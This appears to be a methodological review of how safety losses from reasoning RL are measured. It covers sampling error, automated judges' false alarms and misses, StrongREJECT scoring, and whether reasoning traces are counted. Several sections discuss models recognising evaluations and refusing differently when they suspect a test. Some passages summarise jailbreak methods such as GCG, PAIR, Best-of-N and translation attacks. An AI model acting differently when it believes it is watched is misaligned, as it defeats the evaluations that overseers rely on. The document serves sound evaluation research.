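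An experiment by Fraser and colleagues gives another reason not to assume that the effect sizes carry over to RLVR. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to general questions raised its unsafe rate only slightly, while training it on human-written answers to the same questions raised the rate far more. RLVR likewise trains on the model's own text, so SFT on text the model didn't write may overstate the damage to expect from RLVR. But RLVR also selects which of the model's answers to reinforce, which this experiment did not do.

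### When the requests look like a test

Another weakness of published benchmarks is that a model may have seen similar requests in training. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beyond Safe Answers* that safety training data often resembles public benchmarks, so models memorise what such requests look like and refuse them without understanding the risk. They tested 19 reasoning models on 2,000 requests. The best models gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, but no model's reasoning trace correctly identified all of a request's risks more than 38% of the time. This gap is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can have a sound reason to refuse without listing every risk.

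Memorised refusals that predate the RL run are present in both models, so they don't necessarily bias the RL contrast. They do bias it if they survive RL better than other refusals. The unsafe rate on the benchmark would then stay flat while the model became more willing to answer unfamiliar requests. SORRY-Bench includes reworded versions of its requests, which would allow a partial check.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and some reasoning models write this in their traces. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research in which such remarks became more common during RL, with a large increase after RL aimed only at capabilities. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* followed the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think model through ten checkpoints of its RL stage, using 444 harmful requests and eight responses to each. The share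 of traces that mentioned a possible test rose about 1.5-fold on average, and 2- to 2.5-fold on FORTRESS. SFT had raised this share earlier and DPO had then cut it sharply, so a comparison that starts from the DPO checkpoint has a low baseline.

If recognition makes a model more cautious, an RL run that increases it will hide part of any loss of safety. The effect on the unsafe rate is roughly

(change in the share of responses that mention a test) × (difference in refusal rate between those responses and the rest)

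*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports figures from a study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute. About 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test, and models refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. If the share of responses mentioning a test doubled from 3% to 6% during RL, and the difference in refusals was the full 18 points, the unsafe rate would fall by about half a point. A 20-point rise in the share would lower it by 3.6 points. These calculations probably overestimate the effect of mentioning a test, because the requests that look most like tests also tend to be the ones that models refuse anyway.

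Studies disagree on whether recognising a test causes models to refuse. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that recognition raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rates on FORTRESS. But *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports very small effects across eight open models, including Kimi K2.5. The researchers inserted sentences about being tested into traces that had none, using sentences on unrelated matters as a control. They also cut such remarks out of other traces and had the model continue from there. Neither change shifted the answers much. When they compared unedited traces for the same request, with and without a remark about testing, the largest shift in responses was 3.7 points.

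The two findings may conflict partly because they come from different benchmarks. The team with the null result notes that unsafe answers were rare on its safety benchmark, which left little room for recognition to make the models safer. On FORTRESS, the models that Ri and colleagues tested complied with between 45% and 91% of requests, so a shift would be easier to see.

The direction of the effect can also vary. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) looked at what kind of test Qwen3-32B described in its traces on FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it treated the request as a test of its abilities than when it treated it as a test of safety. Inserting text into the traces shifted compliance in the same direction in 10 of 11 cases, so the framing seems to cause at least part of the difference. RL on math problems could plausibly make a model more likely to treat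 every request as a test of ability, in which case a benchmark would exaggerate the loss of safety.

All of these experiments concern test recognition that appears in the trace, but models can also behave differently without writing anything about a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a study in which fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, with no mention of a test in their traces. Counting remarks about testing before and after RL is a useful check, but an unchanged count doesn't rule out this confound.

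### How large a difference can chance produce?

Suppose researchers give n harmful requests to each of two models, take one response to each, and find unsafe rates near p. If they treat the two sets of responses as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 requests per model and a rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models is 1.96 × √(0.18/100), or about 8.3 points. An increase from 10% to 17% is within that margin, so chance could easily produce it. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, and the margin is wider when the rates are closer to 50%.

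| Requests per model | Margin at a 10% unsafe rate | Margin at a 40% unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.3 points | ±13.6 points |
| 300 | ±4.8 | ±7.8 |
| 440 | ±4.0 | ±6.5 |
| 1,200 | ±2.4 | ±3.9 |
| 1,840 | ±1.9 | ±3.2 |

When both models have a rate of about 10%, reducing the margin of error on the difference to 2 percentage points takes about 1,730 requests. Both models normally receive the same requests, so a paired test can narrow the margin, but many papers publish only the two rates and not the per-request results the test needs.

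If Latif and colleagues used the standard 440 SORRY-Bench requests, the margin of error for their Olmo 3 RL-Zero results is about 6.5 points. The 3.9-point gain in safety after training on math is well within that margin, but the 16.7-point loss after training on a general mix is far outside it.

Sampling several responses to each request helps less than adding new requests. Let pᵢ be the chance of a harmful answer to request i. With K responses to each of n requests, the variance of the measured rate is

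[Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/K] / n

Sampling more responses per request shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first term, which reflects how much the requests differ, can be large. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen gave a safe answer 40.0% of the time. If every request had that same chance, all five sampled answers would have been safe for about 1% of requests. They were all safe for 17.3%, so the model was far more likely to answer some requests safely than others.

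These formulas account for chance in testing but not in training. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed fixes things such as the order of the training examples. Fraser and colleagues measured this effect for SFT. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including further runs on the Llama model's own answers, they tested 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench.

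In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave an unsafe rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this difference may come from the random sampling of responses, since testing a single fine-tuned model five times also gave visibly different scores. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

Small changes in setup had similar effects. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes sampling more random, increased the average unsafe rate of the fine-tuned Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one Llama run could have reached the opposite conclusion. Zheng and colleagues found almost no effect of sampling settings on Qwen3-32B, but its answers were already safe about 96% of the time, which left little room for an effect.

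Fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised the unsafe rate substantially for every seed, so this variation didn't overturn Fraser and colleagues' main result. Variation between seeds matters most when the reported effect is only a few points, as many of the claimed effects of reasoning RL are. Researchers also tend to have only one RL run to test, because RL is expensive and developers usually release a single final model. One run is enough to show that a particular released model became less safe, but not that the RL recipe causes a 4-point loss, because a second run might have produced none. Fraser and colleagues' 9-point spread comes from SFT runs, and RL runs could vary more or less.

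Attack success rates have additional sources of randomness because the attacks often use random search. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that jailbreak scores changed with the attack's random seed, the judge's randomness and the number of times a result had to repeat before it counted. Their test set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a score by 10 points, and their exact figures deserve little weight.

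Chance differences are harder to spot when researchers test many things and report the most striking result. If RL changed nothing and a team ran six independent benchmarks, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one showed a difference outside its 95% margin. The best check is to repeat the test on new requests. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* describes a 22-point effect in a Qwen3 model that was first attributed to the model's written remarks about being tested. The effect disappeared when the analysis was fixed in advance and run on a fresh sample.

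## Can an automated judge compare a model before and after RL?

More requests and repeated runs reduce random error, but they don't help if the judge makes different mistakes on the two models. Judges also differ in what they count as harm.

### What each kind of judge counts as harm

The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and labels the response harmful if it finds none. It therefore gives gibberish, off-topic replies and refusals that use other wording the same label as working malware.

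A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to sort responses into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard is one, and the HarmBench benchmark comes with another. A classifier's definition of harm depends on its training examples. A harmfulness regressor is similar but returns a score, for example from 0 to 1, and researchers count a response as harmful if it scores above a chosen cutoff, often 0.5. The last common kind of judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the request, the response and a written rubric.

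Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three of these approaches on 50 AdvBench requests, eight attacks and three models. One attack translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. Its success rate across the three models was 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model with a rubric. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Phrase matching counts such replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help with the request.

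The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between two models. Under an attack that repeatedly rewords the request, phrase matching put the attack's success rate at 98% on Vicuna and 100% on Qwen3-8B, while the rubric judge put it at 64% and 4%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so their results don't establish which judge is right.

Two judges can also disagree about the effect of training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on harmless questions that they had reworded to sound like something the model would refuse. On AdvBench, 94% of the resulting model's responses contained no refusal phrase, and a rubric judge gave them an average harm score of 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. When 2,000 ordinary dialogue-summary examples were added to the training data, the share of responses without a refusal phrase rose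 to 96%, but the average harm score fell to 1.90. The extra data made the model slightly less safe by phrase matching but considerably safer by the rubric.

### Rubrics that reward useful detail

One widely used rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The judge decides whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With r = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with s and c for the two ratings, the score is

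(1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. The ratings depend partly on how capable the model is. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after RL. Before RL, its answers to the other 20% are vague, with specificity s = 2 and convincingness c = 3, so each scores 0.375. After RL, they are better organised, with s = 4 and c = 4, so each scores 0.75. The average score over all requests doubles from 0.075 to 0.15. If the researchers count scores above 0.5 as harmful, the unsafe rate rises from 0% to 20%, even though the refusal rate hasn't changed.

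Even the rubric's refusal item can depend on capability. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a version of the prompt that counts a response as a refusal if it gives no specific information that would help the user. A weak model that agrees to write a phishing email and then rambles would count as refusing. If RL taught the same model to write coherently, its measured refusal rate would fall even if it were no more willing to help.

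Leaving out the reasoning trace doesn't remove this effect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the StrongREJECT judge only the request and the final answer, but the judge still rates how specific and convincing that answer is.

A judge can reasonably give a more useful answer a higher score, because clear instructions for a crime are more dangerous than muddled ones, and that should matter to anyone deciding whether to release a model. But the higher score doesn't show that RL weakened the model's refusals. Publishing the refusal rate separately from the ratings of the non-refusals would let readers distinguish weaker refusals from more useful answers, provided that the refusal item doesn't also test for usefulness.

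### How a judge can create or hide a safety loss

Recall that TPR is the share of harmful responses that a judge flags, and FPR the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags. With p for the true unsafe rate, the earlier formula for the observed rate rearranges to

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

If the judge has the same error rates before and after RL, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the constant FPR term. The measured change is (TPR − FPR) times the true change. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, the measured change is 88% of the true change, so it slightly understates the effect but has the right direction.

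If the error rates change during RL, the direction can be wrong too. Here are two invented cases with the same starting checkpoint:

| | True unsafe rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10.8% |
| After RL, more false alarms | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18.0% |
| After RL, more missed harm | 15% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 10.7% |

In the false-alarm case, the model might have learned to discuss a dangerous topic at length before refusing, and the judge might flag these responses because of their topic. The evaluator would then report a 7.2-point rise in the unsafe rate that never happened. In the missed-harm case, the model might present harmful instructions in the neutral tone of a worked solution, and the judge often misclassifies such text as harmless. The true unsafe rate would rise by half, but the observed rate would barely change.

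False alarms are usually the bigger danger when the unsafe rate is low, because there are many more safe responses to mislabel. At p = 10%, a one-point rise in FPR raises the observed rate by 0.9 points, while a one-point fall in TPR lowers it by 0.1. Hiding the 5-point loss in the table took a 30-point fall in TPR, but an 8-point rise in FPR was enough to create an apparent loss of 7.2 points.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a real example of the false-alarm problem, though in AI agents with memory, not in RL. A human annotator checked a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge's verdicts on 855 agent responses produced without stored memories and 855 produced with them.

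| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human | 83 of 855 (9.7%) | 177 of 855 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 of 855 (13.3%) | 287 of 855 (33.6%) |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |
| Unsafe responses missed | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |

Memory made the responses less safe, by 11.0 points according to the human labels and 20.2 points according to the judge. The judge's figure is higher mainly because it raised more false alarms on the responses with memory. In that condition the judge also received the retrieved memories, so the extra false alarms may come from that text and not from the style of the responses.

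### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for the true unsafe rate gives

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. The judge's error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses labelled by both humans and the judge. The correction requires TPR to be greater than FPR, since a judge that flags safe and harmful responses equally often gives no information about p.

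The correction works for a comparison before and after RL only if researchers estimate both error rates separately for each checkpoint. In the false-alarm case, the post-RL error rates give (18 − 10)/0.80 = 10%, which is correct. The pre-RL error rates give (18 − 2)/0.88 = 18.2%, so the comparison still shows a loss of safety that did not occur. In the missed-harm case, the pre-RL error rates give 9.9%, but the true rate is 15%. If we apply the judge's error rates for agents without memory to agents with memory, the corrected unsafe rate is 32.0%, compared with 20.7% by the human labels.

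Lee and colleagues show that a calibration set from different data can still work if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the correction can fail when that assumption is false. His judges marked exam answers correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for marking responses harmful or safe. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

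Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but with an interval from about −64 to +53 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (the equivalent of TPR − FPR was only 0.09), and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. Another method, PPI++, starts from the average human label on a sample of the model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to the extent that they reduce uncertainty. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which was the right direction but too large a gap. Fiedler recommends publishing TPR − FPR for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a strong reason not to use a shared correction, but a small difference doesn't make sharing safe.

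Calibrating the judge separately for each checkpoint takes many human labels. Suppose researchers have human labels for 100 safe and 100 harmful responses from each checkpoint in the false-alarm case. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives the corrected difference between the checkpoints a 95% margin of error of about 7.3 points, even if the judge has labelled an unlimited number of responses. That margin is as large as the spurious loss. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimates of FPR, so when the unsafe rate is low, extra human labels are most useful on safe responses.

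### How judges perform on different models and attacks

Papers often justify a judge by its agreement with human labels. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 360 responses from six reasoning models and had them labelled by hand. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 80.9%, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5% and phrase matching 70.2%. These figures exclude 88 responses that the annotators had marked as unsure, and excluding them probably made the judges look more accurate. The figures also pool the six models, so they don't show whether a judge's error rates were similar across models.

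*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results and breaks them down by model and attack. It covers 100 HarmBench requests and four models that were targets of the attacks: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3-32B. The researchers used five ways of asking:

- direct requests, with repeated sampling
- GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request
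- GCG-REINFORCE, which also uses a judge's feedback to optimise that string
- Best-of-N, which samples many responses to randomly altered spellings of the request
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request

Human annotators rated 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated whether the model complied, so instructions that wouldn't work, such as malware that wouldn't run, could still count as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four judges, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 responses, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time for every pair of model and attack.

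Many results were close to chance. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average, and the effect of an attack depended on the target model. Changing the cutoff for a harmful verdict didn't help much. A judge's ability to rank harmful responses above safe ones can be measured independently of the cutoff, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, this measure ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

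These results show that a judge's accuracy can change with the model that wrote the responses, which can make before-and-after comparisons misleading. But they don't show that judges do no better than chance on ordinary safety benchmarks, because the researchers had humans label only the responses that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already scored above 0.5. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to label. The study also provides little evidence about harmful responses that judges miss, since nobody labelled the responses that scored 0.5 or lower.

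The study's published figures are also inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. The percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 is about 22% of 6,642 and the text says that higher harm ratings were rarer. If the counts are right, about four in five of the labelled responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful were harmless.

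*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any one response. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it flags at least one of 1,000 safe responses. A small rise in the false positive rate during RL could therefore greatly increase any attack success rate that counts the best of many attempts.

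The precision correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. Multiplying the observed rate by precision gives the share of all responses that are harmful and caught by the judge, TPR · p. In the false-alarm case above, this share is 9% both before and after RL, which correctly shows no change. It is also 9% before and after RL in the missed-harm case, although the true unsafe rate rose from 10% to 15%. Precision must also be estimated separately for each checkpoint, since it fell from 83% to 50% in the false-alarm case.

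### The effect of style alone

The strongest evidence that writing style affects judges comes from an experiment that changed the style of responses but kept their meaning. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Human annotators who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time, so any change in a judge's error rates larger than this disagreement was due to style.

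The story style caused the most trouble. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the error formula, not measured in the experiment. They show what each judge would report for a model with a true unsafe rate of 10%, if the judge's error rates carried over to that model.

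| Judge | Harm missed: original → story | False alarms: original → story | Reported rate, original | Reported rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 20.6% | 14.2% |

With the same content, the change in style would raise measured safety by 6 to 10 points under three of the judges and lower it by nearly 6 points under Llama Guard. The individual rates are rough because each comes from only 50 responses, so a change from 12% to 18% is a difference of three responses.

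Training on math problems is unlikely to make a model tell stories. It could more plausibly make a model use numbered steps or bullet points, and the bullet-point versions had smaller effects. On those versions, the HarmBench classifier missed 14% of harmful responses and flagged 16% of harmless ones, which would lower its reported rate from 28.6% to 23.0% in the same calculation. That 5.6-point fall is still large compared with many of the changes that studies attribute to RL. Eiras and colleagues didn't test responses from an RL run, so researchers still need to measure how much RL changes a judge's error rates in practice.

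### Checking the judge on both checkpoints

The most direct remedy is to have people label a mix of responses from both checkpoints without seeing which checkpoint wrote each one or what the judge decided. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusals in models that take audio input, did this kind of blind check on 500 responses. Its judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of 186 harmful ones.

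*SARSteer* concludes that its measured attack success rates are upper bounds and that its safety improvement is, if anything, larger than reported. The pooled labels support the first conclusion, at least on average. But the improvement could be smaller than reported if the judge raised more false alarms on the undefended models than on the defended ones, and error rates pooled across both groups can't rule that out.

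The human sample should also include responses that the judge passed as safe. If researchers sample flagged and unflagged responses separately, they can estimate the true unsafe rate without calculating TPR or FPR:

p = (flagged share) × (harmful share of flagged) + (unflagged share) × (harmful share of unflagged)

In the missed-harm case, annotators who read 300 unflagged responses from each checkpoint would expect to find about 3 harmful ones before RL and about 20 after. This difference would be hard to overlook, even though it does not appear in the judge's totals.

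Using several judges is cheaper, and it can reveal when a result depends on the choice of judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message jailbreaks, found that agreement between human labels and a GPT-4.1-mini judge was especially low for two of five models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two newer judges then gave attack success rates about 30 points apart on those two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which also studies multi-message attacks, found that its judges' verdicts on individual responses were only moderately correlated.

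Judges don't always disagree this much. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label about 3,150 responses from Llama-3-8B in ten languages. GPT-4o marked 417 responses unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 478, a difference of about 2% of the total. In a separate sample of 300 responses from fine-tuned models, human annotators marked 136 unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. Opposite errors on individual responses may have cancelled out in these totals. Still, choosing one of these judges over the other on similar data is unlikely to account for a reported safety loss of 20 points.

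Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with humans, because judges can share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, and the judges' averaged scores didn't clearly match the human ratings. Judges of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness, so a trained classifier and a rubric judge make a better pair than two similar classifiers. A judge used for testing should not also have supplied the reward in training. In their safety-restoration experiment, Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to reward safe responses and to test the result, so part of the measured gain could come from the trained model learning what that judge scores highly. RLVR on math avoids this problem because its training uses no safety judge.

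To reduce differences in style, researchers can also have another language model rewrite the responses from both checkpoints in one plain format, then run the judge on the originals and the rewrites. If the safety loss disappears in the rewrites, style probably caused it. Rewriting can introduce errors, for example if the language model omits harmful details or makes a vague answer usable. Human annotators therefore need to check that a sample of rewrites from each checkpoint is as harmful as the originals, as Eiras and colleagues did for their three styles.

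## Should the reasoning trace count, and what does longer output do to the score?

An evaluator also has to choose what text to send the judge. A reasoning model's trace can include instructions that its answer leaves out, so counting the trace can raise the unsafe rate even if the answers are no more harmful than before.

### Three scores for one output

Latif and colleagues define three scores. Let h(z) be 1 if the judge finds substantive harmful help in the text z, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if the response includes a final answer, and 0 if it doesn't. For a single response:

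- Ans = h(answer), calculated only if there is an answer
- Any = max{h(trace), a · h(answer)}
- Full = h(trace and answer together)

Any counts a response as harmful if either of its two parts, judged separately, is found harmful. Full is a single verdict on the whole output. Any and Full average over all responses, while Ans averages only over responses that have an answer.

If every response is complete, Any can't be lower than Ans, because it is the larger of two numbers and one of them is Ans. The gap between them is

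Any − Ans = share of responses with a harmful trace and a safe answer

This share is zero for an instruct model that writes no trace. Now suppose a team scores an instruct model on its answers and a reasoning model on its trace plus its answer. The published difference is then

Any(reasoning) − Ans(instruct) = [Ans(reasoning) − Ans(instruct)] + share of the reasoning model's responses with a harmful trace and a safe answer

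The last term is never negative, so it can only make the reasoning model look worse. If the two models' answers are equally safe, and the reasoning model writes something harmful in its trace before refusing in 5% of cases, the team reports a 5-point safety loss. Using Any for both models doesn't remove the gap, because Any equals Ans for a model without traces.

Any can fall below Ans when some responses are incomplete. Suppose 60 of 100 responses reach an answer, 30 of those answers are harmful, and the judge finds nothing harmful in any trace. Ans is then 30/60, or 50%, while Any is 30/100, or 30%. Any is only guaranteed to be at least c · Ans, where c is the share of responses that reach an answer.

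### How much the choice of score changed the results

Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models on the same harmful requests with thinking on and off. With thinking off, there is no trace to score, so the Any column below has the built-in gap.

| Qwen3 size | Harmful answers, thinking on (%) | Harmful traces (%) | Rise in Ans with thinking (points) | Rise in Any with thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
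| 0.6B | 52.8 | 43.2 | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 40.8 | 33.4 | +9.2 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 18.9 | 17.2 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 20.0 | 15.5 | +1.7 | +5.2 |

Counting the trace added 3 to 4 points at every size. For the 8B model, this tripled the measured effect. The rise in Ans was borderline (p = 0.0535), but the rise in Any was far too large to attribute to chance. A paper that published only one score could report a clear safety loss or a doubtful one, depending on which score it chose.

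The traces were harmful less often than the answers at all four model sizes. A rough estimate from the published counts is that 3.6% of the 8B model's responses had a harmful trace but no harmful answer, and 8.0% had a harmful answer after a trace the judge considered safe. An evaluator who read only the traces would have missed about 40% of the harmful answers.

In their safety-restoration experiment, Latif and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and from versions they had trained further. Full gave a lower rate than Ans for all five models in the comparison, even though the whole output includes the answer. The original model's rate was 16.6% by Ans and 15.4% by Full.

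The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 262 of the original model's responses harmful when it saw only the answer. It labelled 41 of those safe when it saw the whole output. Its instructions said that harmful content anywhere in a response made it unsafe, so at least one of the two verdicts was wrong in each of these 41 cases. Going by the totals, the judge also labelled 26 responses harmful when it saw the whole output but not when it saw only the answer.

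The evaluation code shortened long texts before judging them, which may be part of the explanation. For anything over 6,000 characters, it kept the first 4,000 and the last 2,000. An answer judged by itself is usually short enough to be kept whole, but when a long trace comes before it, the code can remove the beginning of the answer.

Latif and colleagues report only answer scores for the Olmo 3 checkpoints, so their results don't show whether the RL stage changed how often the traces contain harmful help.

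### DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers

In early 2025, Zhou and colleagues compared the reasoning traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, the distilled Llama model. They had GPT-4o judge traces and answers with the same instructions.

| Safe (%) | R1 answers | R1 traces | R1-70b answers | R1-70b traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (policy violations) | 51.6 | 48.5 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| MITRE (cyberattacks) | 7.4 | 4.8 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
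| Code interpreter abuse | 49.6 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 33.2 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The traces were less safe than the answers in all eight comparisons, by between 2 and 14 points. The WildGuard figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper implies that 26.1% of R1's answers were safe, not 33.2%. Scoring the traces would build a large gap into comparisons with models that don't write them. For example, Llama 3.3, which writes no trace, gave safe answers to 52.9% of the AIR-Bench requests. R1-70b is 6.9 points behind it when its answers are scored, and 12.5 points behind when its traces are scored instead.

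These results are the opposite of those for Qwen3, whose traces were harmful less often than its answers. The models, requests, judges and safety standards all differed. On three of the four benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it contained no information that would help with the malicious request, while Latif and colleagues looked for substantive help. A long trace can easily fail the stricter test by mentioning one relevant fact.

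When Zhou and colleagues read the responses, they found two kinds of trace that looked worse than the answer. In one, the trace worked through usable methods before R1 refused, as with the request to infiltrate the United Nations' networks. In the other, the trace identified the problem early and turned to a harmless version of the task. For example, when a user asked how to reword academic articles to get past plagiarism checkers, the trace discussed legitimate paraphrasing techniques. Zhou and colleagues call this kind less unsafe, but they don't give the share of each, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from usable help.

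### How well judges read traces

Most safety classifiers were trained on questions and answers, so reasoning traces fall outside their training data. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 traces from commercial reasoning models. Three human experts judged about half of the texts harmful. The paper scored each tool by F1, which combines precision and recall (another name for TPR) into one figure.

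F1 was lower on traces in all 18 published comparisons, by between 0.2 and 35.2 points. The drop also depended on which model had written the trace. Llama Guard 2's F1 fell by 1.7 points on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 30.6 points on traces from Claude Sonnet 3.7. RL could therefore change a judge's accuracy on traces as well as on answers.

The tools also did badly on answers. When half of the texts are harmful, a tool that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, and only one of the 18 answer scores reached that level. The low F1 scores on this test are therefore not only due to traces being hard to classify.

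*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, found a smaller average drop. It ran 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 outputs from four models, two of which had been edited to suppress refusals. The mean F1 was 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. Flagging everything would have scored about 62% on answers and 63% on traces, so the average classifier was only about 3 points better than that on traces.

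The best classifier, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on traces, a drop of about 2 points. It missed 10.6% of harmful answers and 13.7% of harmful traces, and it wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe answers and 15.8% of safe traces. WildGuard's score dropped about 10 points. Choosing the classifier carefully can therefore remove much of the extra error on traces.

This benchmark's labels also call for some caution. They come mostly from a majority vote of three language models that received the request, trace and answer together. The classifiers received the request with either the trace or the answer, so some of their "errors" on traces may be due to not having the answer.

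Even the best classifier causes a problem for Any, which gives it two chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors on the trace and the answer were independent, it would flag a completely safe output with probability

1 − (1 − 0.158)(1 − 0.148) ≈ 28%

The grader would flag a safe answer from an instruct model only 15% of the time. The comparison would then show a 13-point safety loss even though both models are perfectly safe. Errors on the same request probably tend to occur together, which would make the false loss smaller.

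Traces are hard to judge partly because the meaning of a sentence depends on what follows it. "This activity is illegal" counts as caution if the model goes on to refuse, but as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,018 traces into 56,931 sentences and sorted them into 16 kinds. All the traces came from outputs that Li and colleagues had labelled harmful or partly harmful, but only about 69% of the sentences counted as harmful, while 23% were neutral and 8.5% favoured safety.

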